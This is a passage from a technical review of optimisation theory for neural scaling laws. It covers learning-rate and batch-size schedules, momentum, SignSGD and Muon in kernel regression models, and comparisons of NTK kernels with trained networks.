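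The best share of training to spend on decay shrinks slowly as runs get longer. With a stability limit of 1 and all hidden constants equal to 1, it is about 64 percent for a million-step run and 39 percent for a billion-step run. Li and colleagues point out that language-model developers typically spend 10 to 20 percent of training on the decay. The theory supports the direction of that choice, but the percentage can't be calculated without the constants.

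In the kernel model, the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, and the WSD schedule follows from the stability limit and the slow learning of the weaker modes. Some researchers attribute the success of WSD to a loss surface shaped like a river valley, but this derivation does not require that more complicated shape.

### Fixed shapes and the limit of cosine decay

People usually pick a standard schedule shape and tune only the peak rate. Li and colleagues model this with schedules of the form η₀ ζ(z/N), where the shape ζ falls as (1 − z/N)^p near the end of training. Linear decay has p = 1, and cosine decay has p = 2 because the cosine curve is approximately a parabola where it reaches zero.

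Any shape with p > β − 1 gives the best possible exponent once the peak is tuned. This is a much weaker requirement than p = 2β − 1, and it explains why cosine decay did so well in the table above. When p is smaller than β − 1, the noise behaves as if the capacity exponent were p + 1 instead of β, which Li and colleagues call capacity saturation.

The cause is noise from the last steps. With a peak rate of 1 and n of the N steps remaining, the rate is about (n/N)^p and the remaining intrinsic time is about n^(p+1)/N^p. This time drops below 1 when n is about N^(p/(p+1)), and noise added after that does not have time to fade. These n steps have rates up to about 1/n, so together they add about n × (1/n)² = 1/n, or N^(−p/(p+1)). For cosine decay, p = 2 and this is N^(−2/3), whatever the value of β. Noise from the rest of the run has faded to about N^(−(1−1/β)), which is smaller than N^(−2/3)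 when β exceeds 3. In a million-step run with a peak rate of 1, the last 10,700 steps of cosine decay cover a single unit of intrinsic time.

The table gives the exponent of the excess risk's decay in N for s = 0.8, with the peak learning rate tuned for each N.

| β | Best schedule | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62, with a logarithmic factor |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71, with a logarithmic factor | 0.62 |
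| 4 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Li and colleagues checked the last row by averaging 500 SGD runs. Power decay with a large enough p reached the best rate, and cosine decay followed the slower rate predicted for it.

Saturation affects only targets that the student learns quickly. For s = 0.5 and β = 4, the unlearned signal falls as N^(−1/2), more slowly than the noise that cosine decay leaves behind, so cosine decay still reaches the best exponent. WSD beat cosine decay in Li and colleagues' simulations of that task, but in theory its advantage is a constant factor.

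To improve on the exponent of a constant rate, a schedule must also depend on the total number of steps, N. Suppose the rate instead falls as z^(−δ) with the step count z, a classical choice in optimisation theory, regardless of N. The rate barely changes over the last stretch of training, so the noise term ends near the final rate, N^(−δ), while the signal term is N^(−s(1−δ)). The best choice is δ = s/(1+s), which balances the two terms and gives the same exponent as a constant rate.

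### The exact rate for discrete SGD

The derivations so far use the FSL, which Li and colleagues proved for a continuous model of SGD. For power decay, η_k = η₀ (1 − k/N)^p, they also proved a bound on the loss of ordinary one-pass SGD with discrete steps. They assume that the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as j^(−β) and use a source condition that does not require an exact power law.

For easy tasks, p > β − 1 and a peak rate of order N^(−(1+sβ−β)/(1+sβ)) give

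expected excess risk ≤ constant × N^(−sβ/(1+sβ))

The bound applies to the last iterate, the weights SGD holds when it stops. Earlier proofs gave this rate for an average of the weights over training, but their last-iterate bounds had an extra logarithmic factor. That factor came from exponential decay, and power decay removes it.

For hard tasks, a constant peak learning rate and p > s/(1 − s) give an error that scales as N^(−s). No one-pass schedule with bounded learning rates can guarantee a better exponent. Other methods might achieve one, because the minimax exponent for s = 0.5 and β = 4 is 2/3, while one-pass SGD reaches only 1/2.

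### Growing the batch instead

A larger batch reduces noise just as a smaller learning rate does. In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, Wang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and asked how the batch size b(t) should change over a run on D examples. They minimise

T^(−s) + ∫ K(T−t)/b(t) dt, subject to ∫ b(t) dt = D

This is nearly the same problem as before. In both cases the noise depends on γ, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and a unit of intrinsic time uses 1/γ examples. The same inequality therefore applies, and the best batch size is proportional to √K(T−t):

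b(t) ∝ (T − t + 1)^(1/(2β)−1)

The exponent is −3/4 for β = 2 and −7/8 for β = 4, so the batch size grows slowly at first and very steeply at the end.

For easy tasks, the batch grows throughout training. The excess risk falls as D^(−sβ/(1+sβ)), as it does under the best learning-rate schedule, but training takes far fewer steps, of order D^(β/(1+sβ)). In the worked example with s = 1 and β = 2, training on a million examples at a constant learning rate of 0.1 would take about 27,600 steps instead of a million, and the batch would grow from about 10 examples to about 4,000.

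For hard tasks, the batch would have to start below the smallest size allowed, which in practice depends on how many processors share the work. The best schedule keeps the batch at that minimum for most of training, because hard tasks need many steps and a small batch gives more steps from the same data. The batch then grows with the same exponent. For s = 0.5 and β = 4, this growth phase takes up a share of training of order D^(−1/7), as the learning-rate decay does.

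Wang and colleagues tested both regimes with discrete SGD, using β = 2 with s = 1 and s = 0.4. The final loss followed the predicted rates of D^(−2/3) and D^(−0.4), respectively.

Changing the batch size interrupts training, so developers prefer to do it only a few times. Wang and colleagues therefore solved the case of a single switch from batch size B₁ to a larger B₂, with both sizes fixed as D grows. For easy tasks, it is best to use B₂ from the start. For hard tasks, the best share of data to leave for B₂ shrinks at the same rate as the share used in the growth phase above. The results differ because noise from the small batches remains after the switch and fades as T^(−(1−1/β)). For easy tasks, this noise fades more slowly than the signal error, so the small-batch phase does more harm than good.

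### Catching up after a late switch

Compare a run that switches from B₁ to B₂ at intrinsic time t* with one that uses B₂ throughout. At the same learning rate and step count, both have covered the same intrinsic time, so their signal terms are equal. At the switch, the losses differ only in accumulated noise:

G ≈ ησ² (1/B₁ − 1/B₂)

After the switch, both runs add noise at the same rate, and the gap is whatever remains of the old difference. Integrating the forgetting kernel over the noise from before t* shows that, after a further intrinsic time d, the gap is about

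G (1 + d)^(−(1−1/β))

How fast the gap closes depends on β and not on s. However, the gap matters only relative to the large-batch run's loss, which is at least of order t*^(−s). The switched run comes within a given percentage of that loss after a time proportional to t*^(s/(1−1/β)). For s = 0.5 and β = 4 the exponent is 2/3, so switching 1,000 times later makes the catch-up only 100 times longer. For easy tasks the exponent is above 1, and the catch-up takes a larger fraction of the run the later the switch is made.

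This estimate ignores the noise floor of the large-batch run, and including it can only shorten the catch-up. If the batch size doubles, G is the same size as that floor. With β = 4, the gap falls to a tenth of the floor after about 20 units of intrinsic time, no matter how late the switch happens. With β = 1.5, the same drop takes about 1,000 units, because noise decays more slowly with a richer kernel.

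A run that doubles its batch size after 80 percent of its steps uses 40 percent fewer examples than one that uses the larger batch throughout, and takes the same number of steps. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues with s = 0.3 and β = 1.5, the loss dropped quickly to the large-batch curve whether the batch size was increased early or late. The exponent of t* in that case is 0.9, so the speed probably comes more from the constants than from a difference in scaling. They also saw a fast catch-up in language models.

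### The same problem solved by optimal control

Bordelon and Mori (2026) reached most of these results by a different route in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*. They start from an exact recursion for the mean squared error in each weight under discrete SGD with normally distributed features. (They call their model a random feature model, but the student keeps the teacher's leading features, as in Li and colleagues' top-M case.) They then treat the learning rate at every step as a free variable and minimise the final loss numerically. The calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the schedule and leaves no constants unknown.

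They then approximated the recursion for long runs and solved the result with optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards the best final state. Because the noise term does not depend explicitly on the step number, Noether's theorem implies that some quantity stays constant along the best path. That quantity is K(T−t) η², the noise from each step that remains in the final loss. This is the same condition that Li and colleagues obtained from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

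The two analyses agree on the boundary at s = 1 − 1/β, the decay exponent 2β − 1, the shrinking share of the final decay and the condition p > β − 1 for fixed shapes. Bordelon and Mori also find that the best power-law schedule in the step count does no better than a constant rate. Their numerical results support the exponents:

| Task | Constant rate | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: s = 0.5, β = 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
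| Easy: s = 1.25, β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

In the hard case, the numerically optimised schedule is smooth, even where the decay begins, because the stability limit comes from the recursion and not from a fixed ceiling. The share of training spent on the decay still shrank as predicted. Bordelon and Mori note that one-pass SGD is not the best method for hard tasks, and cite earlier work that reached the minimax rate by making multiple passes over the data and averaging the weights.

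When learning rate and batch size can both change, the solution is a family of schedules that all reach the same final loss. Any learning-rate schedule with the right total intrinsic time reaches this loss if the batch size is adjusted to compensate. The fastest of these schedules uses the largest stable learning rate and a growing batch size. On an easy task with 100,000 examples, it matched the scaling of the best learning-rate schedule in 33 times fewer steps.

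For hard tasks, Bordelon and Mori propose growing the batch over the whole run. Its size at any given fraction of the run does not increase with the amount of data, D. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the batch at its minimum size until near the end. Both schedules give a loss of order D^(−s), but the constants differ. If the minimum batch size is 1 and β = 4, growing the batch from the start uses up the data in D/8 steps, while the late-growth schedule takes nearly D steps when D is large. For s = 0.5, early growth therefore gives a loss about 2.8 times higher.

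Bordelon and Mori also optimised momentum together with the learning rate. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones. The loss fell at the same rate as with plain SGD on easy tasks and faster on hard ones, but they have only numerical evidence for the faster rate and no formula for the new exponent. Li and colleagues leave momentum to future work.

### Reusing a learning rate for a longer run

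Developers would like to tune the learning rate on short runs and reuse it on long ones. In the theory, this works for hard tasks if the schedule decays, because the best peak learning rate is always the stability limit. For easy tasks, the best peak falls as the run gets longer. With s = 1 and β = 2, it falls as N^(−1/3), so a rate tuned on a run 1,000 times shorter would be ten times too high. Without decay, the best rate falls with run length for both hard and easy tasks.

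Bordelon and Mori looked for this pattern in residual networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-5M. With a constant learning rate, the best value fell as the runs got longer. With a decay to zero, it stayed about the same, and a decay confined to a shrinking share of the run beat a decay over the whole run. The theory predicts both decay results for hard tasks. The exponents that Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan measured for the initial NTK of such networks give s of about 0.08, far below the boundary of 0.5 for hard tasks.

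For GPT-2-style transformers with 125 million non-embedding parameters, however, the best peak learning rate fell as training got longer, even under cosine decay. This is the pattern for an easy task, but Wang and colleagues found that late batch-size switches work best for language models, which is the pattern for a hard one. Both theories describe plain SGD, but Bordelon and Mori trained their transformers with Adam, which rescales each weight's update, so the falling rate may reflect the optimiser more than the values of s and β.

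## Momentum, sign-based and Muon-type optimisers

Plain SGD moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient, but developers train most large networks with methods that average past gradients or rescale them. In the teacher–student model, such a method can change how fast the student learns each mode and how much noise each step adds. It improves an exponent only if its advantage over SGD keeps growing with the length of the run; otherwise it saves a fixed percentage of the work.

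### Momentum

Momentum keeps a running sum y of past gradients g and adds it to the update:

y ← (1 − δ) y + g, then v ← v − γ₂ g − γ₃ y

With the usual δ = 0.1, a gradient stays in y for about ten steps and moves the weights by γ₃/δ times itself in total. The average gradient hardly changes over so few steps, so the method behaves like SGD with a learning rate of γ₂ + γ₃/δ. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett et al., 2025) proves that constant momentum leaves every scaling exponent unchanged.

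To change an exponent, the memory has to lengthen during training. Nesterov's accelerated method, a classic of optimisation theory, does this by replacing δ with δ/(1 + k) at step k. With noisy gradients from small batches it diverges, because old noise builds up in y. Ferbach and colleagues keep the lengthening memory and make γ₃ smaller. They call the method dimension-adapted Nesterov acceleration (DANA). Their student has M random features, β is above 1 and the labels are noiseless. Its loss follows the same formula as under SGD, but with a different intrinsic time. For a batch size of 1 and up to constants, the intrinsic time after k steps is

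t ≈ γ₂ k + (∫₀ᵏ √γ₃(z) dz)²

If γ₃ is constant, the second term grows as k², but training is stable only if γ₃ is at most of order 1/M. The momentum term is then k²/M, which overtakes the SGD term only after about M steps. A better choice comes from the moving boundary between learned and unlearned modes. By step k the student is using only about k^(1/β) modes, so γ₃ can be of order k^(−1/β), which is much larger than 1/M early in training. This gives

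t ~ k^(2−1/β), unlearned signal ~ k^(−s(2−1/β))

For s = 0.5 and β = 4, the loss exponent rises from 0.5 with SGD to 0.875 with DANA using decaying γ₃. With all constants set to 1, a student with ten features reaches its error floor after 10,000 steps of SGD, about 320 steps of DANA with constant γ₃, or about 190 steps with decaying γ₃. For a compute budget C, the excess risk falls as C^(−0.61) with decaying γ₃, compared with C^(−0.4) for SGD. In simulations with up to 12,800 features, the fitted loss exponents were within 0.09 of the predictions.

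Label noise would limit this gain, because for s = 0.5 and β = 4 the minimax exponent for noisy examples is 2/3, below 0.875. On easy tasks, SGD with a good schedule already reaches the limit. This fits Bordelon and Mori's numerical finding that optimised momentum improves the exponent only on hard tasks.

In practice β is unknown, so Ferbach and colleagues write γ₃ ~ k^(−κ) and search for the best κ. The theory predicts divergence for κ below 1/β, the largest gain at 1/β, and no gain over SGD for κ of 1 or more. They trained two-layer LSTM language models on web text and saw the same pattern. Training diverged for κ below 0.6, the loss exponent was better than SGD's between 0.6 and 0.9, and the two methods matched at 1. The best value, about 0.7, would correspond to β ≈ 1.4, but nobody has measured β for these networks independently.

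*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models, which combines momentum, division by the recent size of each weight's gradient, and weight decay. The resulting optimiser, ADANA, averages gradients over a fixed fraction of the run so far, so its memory has a constant length on a logarithmic time scale. It damps the momentum term with the same exponent κ and reduces weight decay as 1/k.

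The experiments used transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At κ = 0.85, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as ADANA to reach the same loss, and ADANA's advantage grew with model size. At κ = 0.75, its advantage shrank with size, as did Muon's advantage over AdamW. The decaying weight decay alone accounted for about 10 percent. A better exponent would produce a growing advantage, but the fitted curve for each optimiser adds two power laws to a shared floor, so no single exponent describes the difference.

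Ferbach and colleagues proved that Adam with lengthening momentum, and without its usual small stabilising constant, diverges when some weights rarely receive gradients, as the embeddings of rare words do. One of their variants of ADANA corrects for this by tracking how often each weight receives a meaningful update. The kernel theory leaves out this divergence, and features that are almost always zero also violate the hypercontractivity assumption behind the FSL.

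### SignSGD

SignSGD moves every weight by the same amount η, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Adam reduces to signSGD when its two running averages retain nothing from past gradients.

At first sight the sign discards the size of the gradient, but gradient noise brings it back. Suppose the gradient on weight j has mean μ_j and its noise, for a batch of B examples, has standard deviation a_j/√B. If the noise is much larger than the mean, the average sign is about 0.8 √B μ_j/a_j. A weight with a weak gradient still gets the right sign slightly more often than the wrong one. The mean gradient is λ_j (v_j − θ*_j), and with label noise of order 1 the noise scale a_j is about √λ_j, so

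average update of v_j ≈ −0.8 η √B √λ_j (v_j − θ*_j)

The student therefore learns mode j at a rate proportional to √λ_j instead of λ_j. In the two-feature example, the first weight learns 10 times faster than the second instead of 100 times.

Wang and colleagues turned this into an FSL for SignSGD. With intrinsic time t = √B Σ η, their result is

excess risk ≈ t^(−2s) + Σ_i K(t − t_i) η_i², with K(t) ~ t^(−(2−2/β))

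Under SignSGD, the signal exponent doubles because the student has learned t^(2/β) modes by time t. The forgetting kernel falls more slowly than under SGD, where its exponent is 2 − 1/β, because SignSGD adds equal noise to every weight, while SGD adds little to the modes where noise decays slowly.

With the best learning-rate schedule and a batch size of 1, the excess risk falls with the number of examples D at the following exponents:

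| Task | Range of s for β = 4 | SGD | SignSGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 1 − 1/β | 0.75 or more | sβ/(1+sβ) | sβ/(1+sβ) |
| ½ − 1/β ≤ s < 1 − 1/β | 0.25 to 0.75 | s | sβ/(1+sβ) |
| s < ½ − 1/β | below 0.25 | s | 2s |

For s = 0.5 and β = 4, ten times as much data cuts the excess risk by a factor of 4.6 with SignSGD and 3.2 with SGD. On easy tasks SignSGD is no more data-efficient than SGD, but it can use much larger batches. For s = 1 and β = 4, the largest batch that preserves the small-batch risk grows as D^0.2 for SGD and D^0.6 for SignSGD. With D = 10^6 examples and all constants equal to 1, training at that batch size takes about 63,000 steps with SGD and 250 with SignSGD. As the batch size B grows within these limits, the learning rate should rise in proportion to B for SGD but only as √B for SignSGD.

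These gains depend on two conditions. The noise on each weight must grow with the curvature along it, so that dividing by the noise scale compensates for small eigenvalues. The weights must also correspond to the kernel's modes, because SignSGD acts on each weight separately. In simulations, Wang and colleagues broke the first condition by making the noise equal in all directions and the second by rotating the features. Either change reduced SignSGD's advantage, and partly aligning the noise with curvature was not enough to preserve it. The law also takes effect only after an initial phase in which gradients are larger than their noise and weights move at constant speed.

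They then trained a Llama-style language model with about 0.1 billion parameters. A formula of this form, with seven constants fitted to SignSGD runs at batch sizes of 64 and 128, accurately predicted the loss at a batch size of 256. The formula for plain SGD described the effect of batch size less accurately, because its intrinsic time contains no √B.

Most of this theory assumes that label noise dominates. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) studied random features with mainly noiseless labels and compared SignSGD with the SGD results of Paquette, Xiao and colleagues. When gradient noise dominates the loss, the excess risk can fall faster with compute under SignSGD than under SGD. A WSD schedule improves the exponent further when the eigenvalues decay quickly but the target's coefficients decay slowly.

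### Rescaling the learning rate

Adaptive optimisers also change the overall size of the update. Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, isolated this effect with normalised SGD, which divides the whole gradient by its length. The update has the same direction as in SGD, but its effective learning rate, η/|g|, rises as the gradient shrinks.

For small steps, normalisation only speeds up the clock. Let t be the intrinsic time, the running sum of effective learning rates. The loss falls as t^(−s), and since its rate of decrease is |g|², the gradient length falls as t^(−(1+s)/2). Each step covers an intrinsic time proportional to 1/|g|, so dt/dk ~ t^((1+s)/2). Solving this for s < 1 gives

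t ~ k^(2/(1−s)), loss ~ k^(−2s/(1−s))

For s = 0.5 the loss falls as k^(−2) instead of k^(−1/2). At s = 1 it falls exponentially, and for larger s the formula gives zero loss after a finite number of steps.

The acceleration is temporary. For s = 0.5, the effective learning rate grows as k³, so it soon becomes so large that training is only just stable, and then it stops rising. The student then behaves as if trained by SGD at a constant rate, and the exponent returns to s. SGD at the largest stable rate from the first step would have covered at least as much intrinsic time. In this model, normalisation therefore finds a good learning rate automatically but does not improve the long-run exponent.

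Lavie and colleagues found that the effective rate can stop rising because of too few features, noise from small batches, or the curvature of the leading mode. When batch noise is the limit and the batch is small, the effective rate settles near 2B divided by the sum of the eigenvalues, the rate at which one-pass SGD diverges. Doubling the batch then nearly halves the number of steps at almost the same total compute. Once the leading mode sets the limit, larger batches no longer help.

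They tested the theory on linearised residual networks, using the CIFAR-5M task from Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan. The measured exponents were similar, β ≈ 1.8 and s ≈ 0.08, so the predicted loss exponent is 0.18 during the acceleration and 0.08 afterwards. Halving the loss should take about 45 times as many steps during the acceleration and about 4,000 times as many later. The measured curves followed the accelerated slope and then bent towards the slower one. The predictions were based only on the NTK's eigenvalues, the target's coefficients, the width and the batch size. Because the networks were linearised, the test does not cover feature learning.

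### Muon in matrix regression

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients, as momentum does, and factors the average as UΣVᵀ, where the singular values in Σ give the strength of each update direction. It then moves the weights by −η UVᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal.

A student with a weight vector has no matrix structure for Muon to use, so *Phases of Muon* (Paquette, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) gives the student an N × N weight matrix W. The student predicts xᵀWx' from two random input vectors x and x', and a teacher of the same form provides noiseless labels. The gradient from a single example is the outer product of two vectors, as it is for one layer of a deep network.

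With large batches, Muon learns each mode at a rate proportional to √λ_j, as SignSGD does. However, Muon does so in any basis, because rotating the weight matrix also rotates its singular vectors. If the modes point in random directions relative to the weights, SignSGD loses this benefit and learns each mode at a rate proportional to λ_j, as SGD does.

The batch has to be large enough to reveal the weak directions. If m is the fraction of the old average that Muon keeps at each step, the relevant batch size is B(1+m)/(1−m), or 19B for m = 0.9. When this is well below N and β > 1, Muon speeds up only about that many leading modes. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) proved that if the gradient noise is the same in all directions and much larger than the gradient, Muon's average update is a multiple of the gradient, so the relative speeds of the modes are the same as under SGD.

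Paquette and colleagues then compared the number of steps that each method needs to reach a loss of order ε, with a constant learning rate chosen so that noise levels off at ε. For s < 1, it grows as ε^(−1/(2s)) for Muon and ε^(−1/s) for SignSGD in a random basis. Muon has the better exponent, but it also adds as much noise to the weak modes as to the strong ones. The level of its noise depends on the sum of √λ_j, which grows with N when β < 2 and forces Muon to use a smaller learning rate. In terms of s and β, the outcome for batches of at least N examples is:

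| Exponents | Faster method |
|---|---|
| β > 2, s < 2 | Muon |
| β > 2, s > 2 | equal up to a constant |
| 1 < β < 2, s < 3 − 2/β | SignSGD for a high target loss, Muon for a low one |
| 1 < β < 2, s > 3 − 2/β | SignSGD |

For β = 1.5 and s = 0.8, the crossover is at a loss of order N^(−0.4), which is about 0.06 for N = 1,024, and simulated Muon runs matched the predicted slopes. For the same β and s = 2.3, Muon needs about 2.4 times as many steps as SignSGD, however low the target loss.

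If all the eigenvalues are equal, Muon has nothing to equalise. After tuning both learning rates, Paquette and colleagues found that one Muon step makes as much progress as 0.5 to 1.46 SignSGD steps. Muon's best learning rate is larger by a factor of order √N when batches are large, which agrees with a rule practitioners had found by experiment. Practical versions of Muon approximate UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which leave the weakest directions weak. The same study found that with small batches, this approximation beat exact equalisation of the strengths, because the weakest directions are mostly noise.

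### Muon in a model of associative memory

A second analysis of Muon, *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a different solvable model, and its exponents do not translate into s and β. The model is a single weight matrix trained to store question–answer pairs. It uses softmax and the cross-entropy loss, so the loss is not quadratic in the weights. The question vectors are orthogonal to one another, as are the answer vectors. The pairs are divided into groups whose frequencies fall as i^(−p) for some p > 1, and a fraction of the labels are random.

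Gradient descent learns each pair at a speed proportional to its frequency, so rare pairs hold back the total loss. Muon's update is close to the identity matrix in the space of pairs, so it learns common and rare pairs at nearly the same speed. After T steps, the excess losses satisfy, apart from logarithmic factors,

gradient descent: at least T^(−(1−1/p)), Muon: at most T^(−2)

For p = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 2. Both methods use exact gradients, so the theorem counts steps, not examples. It also assumes that T grows in proportion to the p-th power of the number of groups. A version of SignSGD that works in the space of pairs achieves Muon's rate, but it would require knowing the vectors in advance. In ordinary SignSGD, the common pairs dominate the direction of each step. In simulations, normalised gradient descent was faster than ordinary gradient descent but slower than Muon, so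 the larger steps explain only part of Muon's gain.

Li and colleagues also trained a LLaMA-style model with about 100 million parameters on up to 10 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate for each amount of data. The excess loss fell more steeply under Muon than under SGD, which agrees with their theory and with kernel regression on hard tasks. The experiment left out AdamW, the comparison that matters most to developers.

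### Exponent or constant in language models

Evidence on AdamW and Muon is mixed. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) collects earlier findings that Muon matches AdamW with 52 percent of the compute, and that its advantage shrinks to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Neither finding shows whether the exponent changes. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss, but the fitted exponents were both about 0.05, which suggests a constant-factor gain. However, the fit used the total loss without subtracting the irreducible part. Most of the loss was probably irreducible, and if so, even a large difference between the exponents of the excess loss would barely show.

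*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fits one set of exponents to a reference optimiser and gives each other optimiser only its own constant factors. This makes the fits more stable, but they can't test whether the optimiser changes the exponents.

*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports the strongest evidence that optimisers share an exponent. Seven optimisers produced different loss curves, but after tuning, the loss fell roughly as D^(−1/3) with the amount of data D for all of them. The paper builds on explanations that need no power law in the data. Kernel regression also predicts the same data exponent for SGD and SignSGD, but only on easy tasks. An exponent of 1/3 would require sβ = 0.5, and the task would then be easy for SGD only if β is at most 1.5.

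### What a fitted β measures

Under SignSGD, the speed of mode j falls as j^(−β/2), while each mode's share of the initial risk is unchanged. The loss therefore follows the SGD formula for a kernel with capacity exponent β/2 and source exponent 2s. For example, fitting the SGD formula to a SignSGD run on a task with β = 4 and s = 0.5, using SignSGD's intrinsic time, should return β = 2 and s = 1. Only the product sβ, a property of the target, stays the same, so it is safer than β or s alone for comparing runs with different optimisers. Muon has the same effect as SignSGD on the modes that its batches can resolve.

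The substitution also changes which tasks count as easy. A task with β = 4 and s = 0.5 is hard for SGD, but its effective exponents under SignSGD put it in the easy regime. The best peak learning rate then falls with run length as D^(−1/3) instead of staying at the stability limit, which could explain why Bordelon and Mori saw the best peak fall for transformers trained with Adam. The value of β at which cosine decay starts to fall short on easy tasks also rises, from 3 for SGD to 6 for SignSGD. If the kernel's own β is below 2, the effective exponent is below 1, outside the range the SGD theory covers.

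For a real network, the conversion factor is uncertain. Adam would halve β only if gradient noise followed the curvature and the weights lined up with the modes, and a partial match could give anything between β/2 and β. For example, if ADANA's best κ of 0.85 is read as 1/β, the effective β is about 1.2, which would mean a kernel exponent of about 2.4 if Adam had halved it. Ferbach and colleagues regard the value of κ as unexplained, but point to another possible explanation, the exponent of about 0.88 that describes how uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows.

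Kernel regression also assumes that the optimiser does not change the features. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) compared 160-million-parameter GPT-2 models trained with AdamW and Muon, and measured scaling exponents for matrix rank. On rare tokens, the exponent was at most 0.44 in the reliable AdamW runs and at least 0.80 with Muon, across all the learning rates tested. These exponents are not values of β, but they suggest that the choice of optimiser changes the spectrum of what a network learns as well as how fast it learns.

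## Networks whose kernel changes during training

Kernel regression keeps the student's features fixed, but an ordinary network's features change as it trains. To measure the effect of this simplification, several groups have trained networks and fixed kernels on the same data. The cleanest comparison is between a network and its own NTK. The two agree exactly at infinite width and small learning rates, so any gap comes from the network's finite width or the training procedure used in practice.

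### Fixed kernels against trained networks

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, made the broadest comparison, on the full CIFAR-10 data set. They used three ReLU architectures: a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units, and two convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels. One convolutional network flattens its last layer into a list before the output, and the other averages that layer over all image positions (pooling). For each architecture, they ran ridge regression with the infinite-width NTK, tuning the ridge. Their basic training used a small constant learning rate and no regularisation, to stay close to the theory. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

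| Architecture | NTK | Network, basic training | Average of 64 such networks | Network with large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.1 | 47.8 | 58.1 | 55.3 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 66.6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 69.0 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 77.0 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 83.0 |

The fixed kernel outperforms the fully connected network even after tuning. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks closes that gap, so the single network did worse mainly because of its random initial weights. The network with pooling outperforms the kernel under basic training, and the tricks in the last column widen its lead. Large learning rates and weight decay break the match between network and kernel, even at large width. Some of the pooled network's advantage depends on the data. When Lee and colleagues rescaled the images to even out the variance across directions,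 the kernel reached 83.2 percent and the network 84.9.

After more than 10 million training steps, the linear expansion of the pooled network still got fewer than 90 percent of the training images right. Its test accuracy was about 70 percent, lower than that of both the infinite-width kernel and the real network. Pooling shrinks the kernel's small eigenvalues relative to the large ones by a factor of about 1,024 (the number of pixels), so the linear model learns the corresponding modes extremely slowly. Chizat and colleagues had earlier tested linearised networks that also failed to fit their training data, so part of the gap they reported may have come from slow training rather than poor features.

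The ranking of two methods by accuracy can change with the amount of data, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared data exponents instead. They trained a small convolutional network in the NTK parametrisation to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. They used the same optimiser to train the network's own NTK from the start of training and the infinite-width NTK, and stopped each of the three at its best moment.

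| Model | Data exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own NTK at the start | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |

The gap remained in every variation tested. The network's exponent was 0.276 with a quarter of the channels and 0.279 with 16 times as many. It was 0.262 with a learning rate ten times lower and 0.333 with one three times higher. Full-batch gradient descent, training without momentum and training to convergence all gave exponents between 0.29 and 0.31.

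Since the network becomes its kernel at infinite width, and the kernel has a higher error, enough extra width must make the network worse. Vyas and colleagues saw this begin with 4,000 training images, where the network's error fell with width and then started to rise towards the kernel's. On a second task, telling odd from even house numbers with 1,000 images, they could reach a width of 4,096 channels, and the error rose more. The theorems that guarantee lazy training need a width much larger than the number of training examples, a condition that practical networks almost never meet.

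### How fast the kernel moves

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the NTK of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They computed the kernel matrix on a set of images at different epochs and measured one minus the cosine of the angle between two such matrices, which ignores changes in the kernel's overall scale. By this measure, the kernel changed quickly for the first two or three epochs, then settled to a slow, constant speed that never reached zero. A constant learning rate gave the same pattern, so the slowdown did not come from a decaying schedule.

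The early phase of training also determines which low-loss region the network ends up in. Fort and colleagues trained two copies of a partly trained network on different random batches. Copies made in the first few epochs ended in separate low-loss regions, with higher error on the straight line between them. Copies made later in training ended in the same region. The kernel began to change more slowly at about the time of this switch.

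Vyas and colleagues dispute that there is a fast phase followed by a slow one. They took the network's kernel at many points in training, fitted each one to the whole training set, and plotted the test error against training time on logarithmic axes. The error stayed flat for about 140 batches, roughly half an epoch, and then fell along a straight line until they stopped after 32 epochs. The two sets of measurements are compatible, because any power law looks fast and then slow on ordinary axes. On this reading, the third epoch is not special, and the features improve steadily for as long as the network trains. Kernel measurements in Bordelon and colleagues' *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* also show substantial change throughout training.

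The flat stretch also shows how long this network trained like its initial kernel, which was about 1 percent of the run.

In *The proton structure one mode at a time*, Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026) trained a small network, with 763 parameters, to recover eight functions describing how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. The data were 2,968 synthetic measurements generated from known functions plus noise, so the known functions act as the teacher and the network as the student. They trained 120 copies of the network by plain gradient descent for 20,000 epochs and compared each with the kernel formula, which needs only the NTK at one moment.

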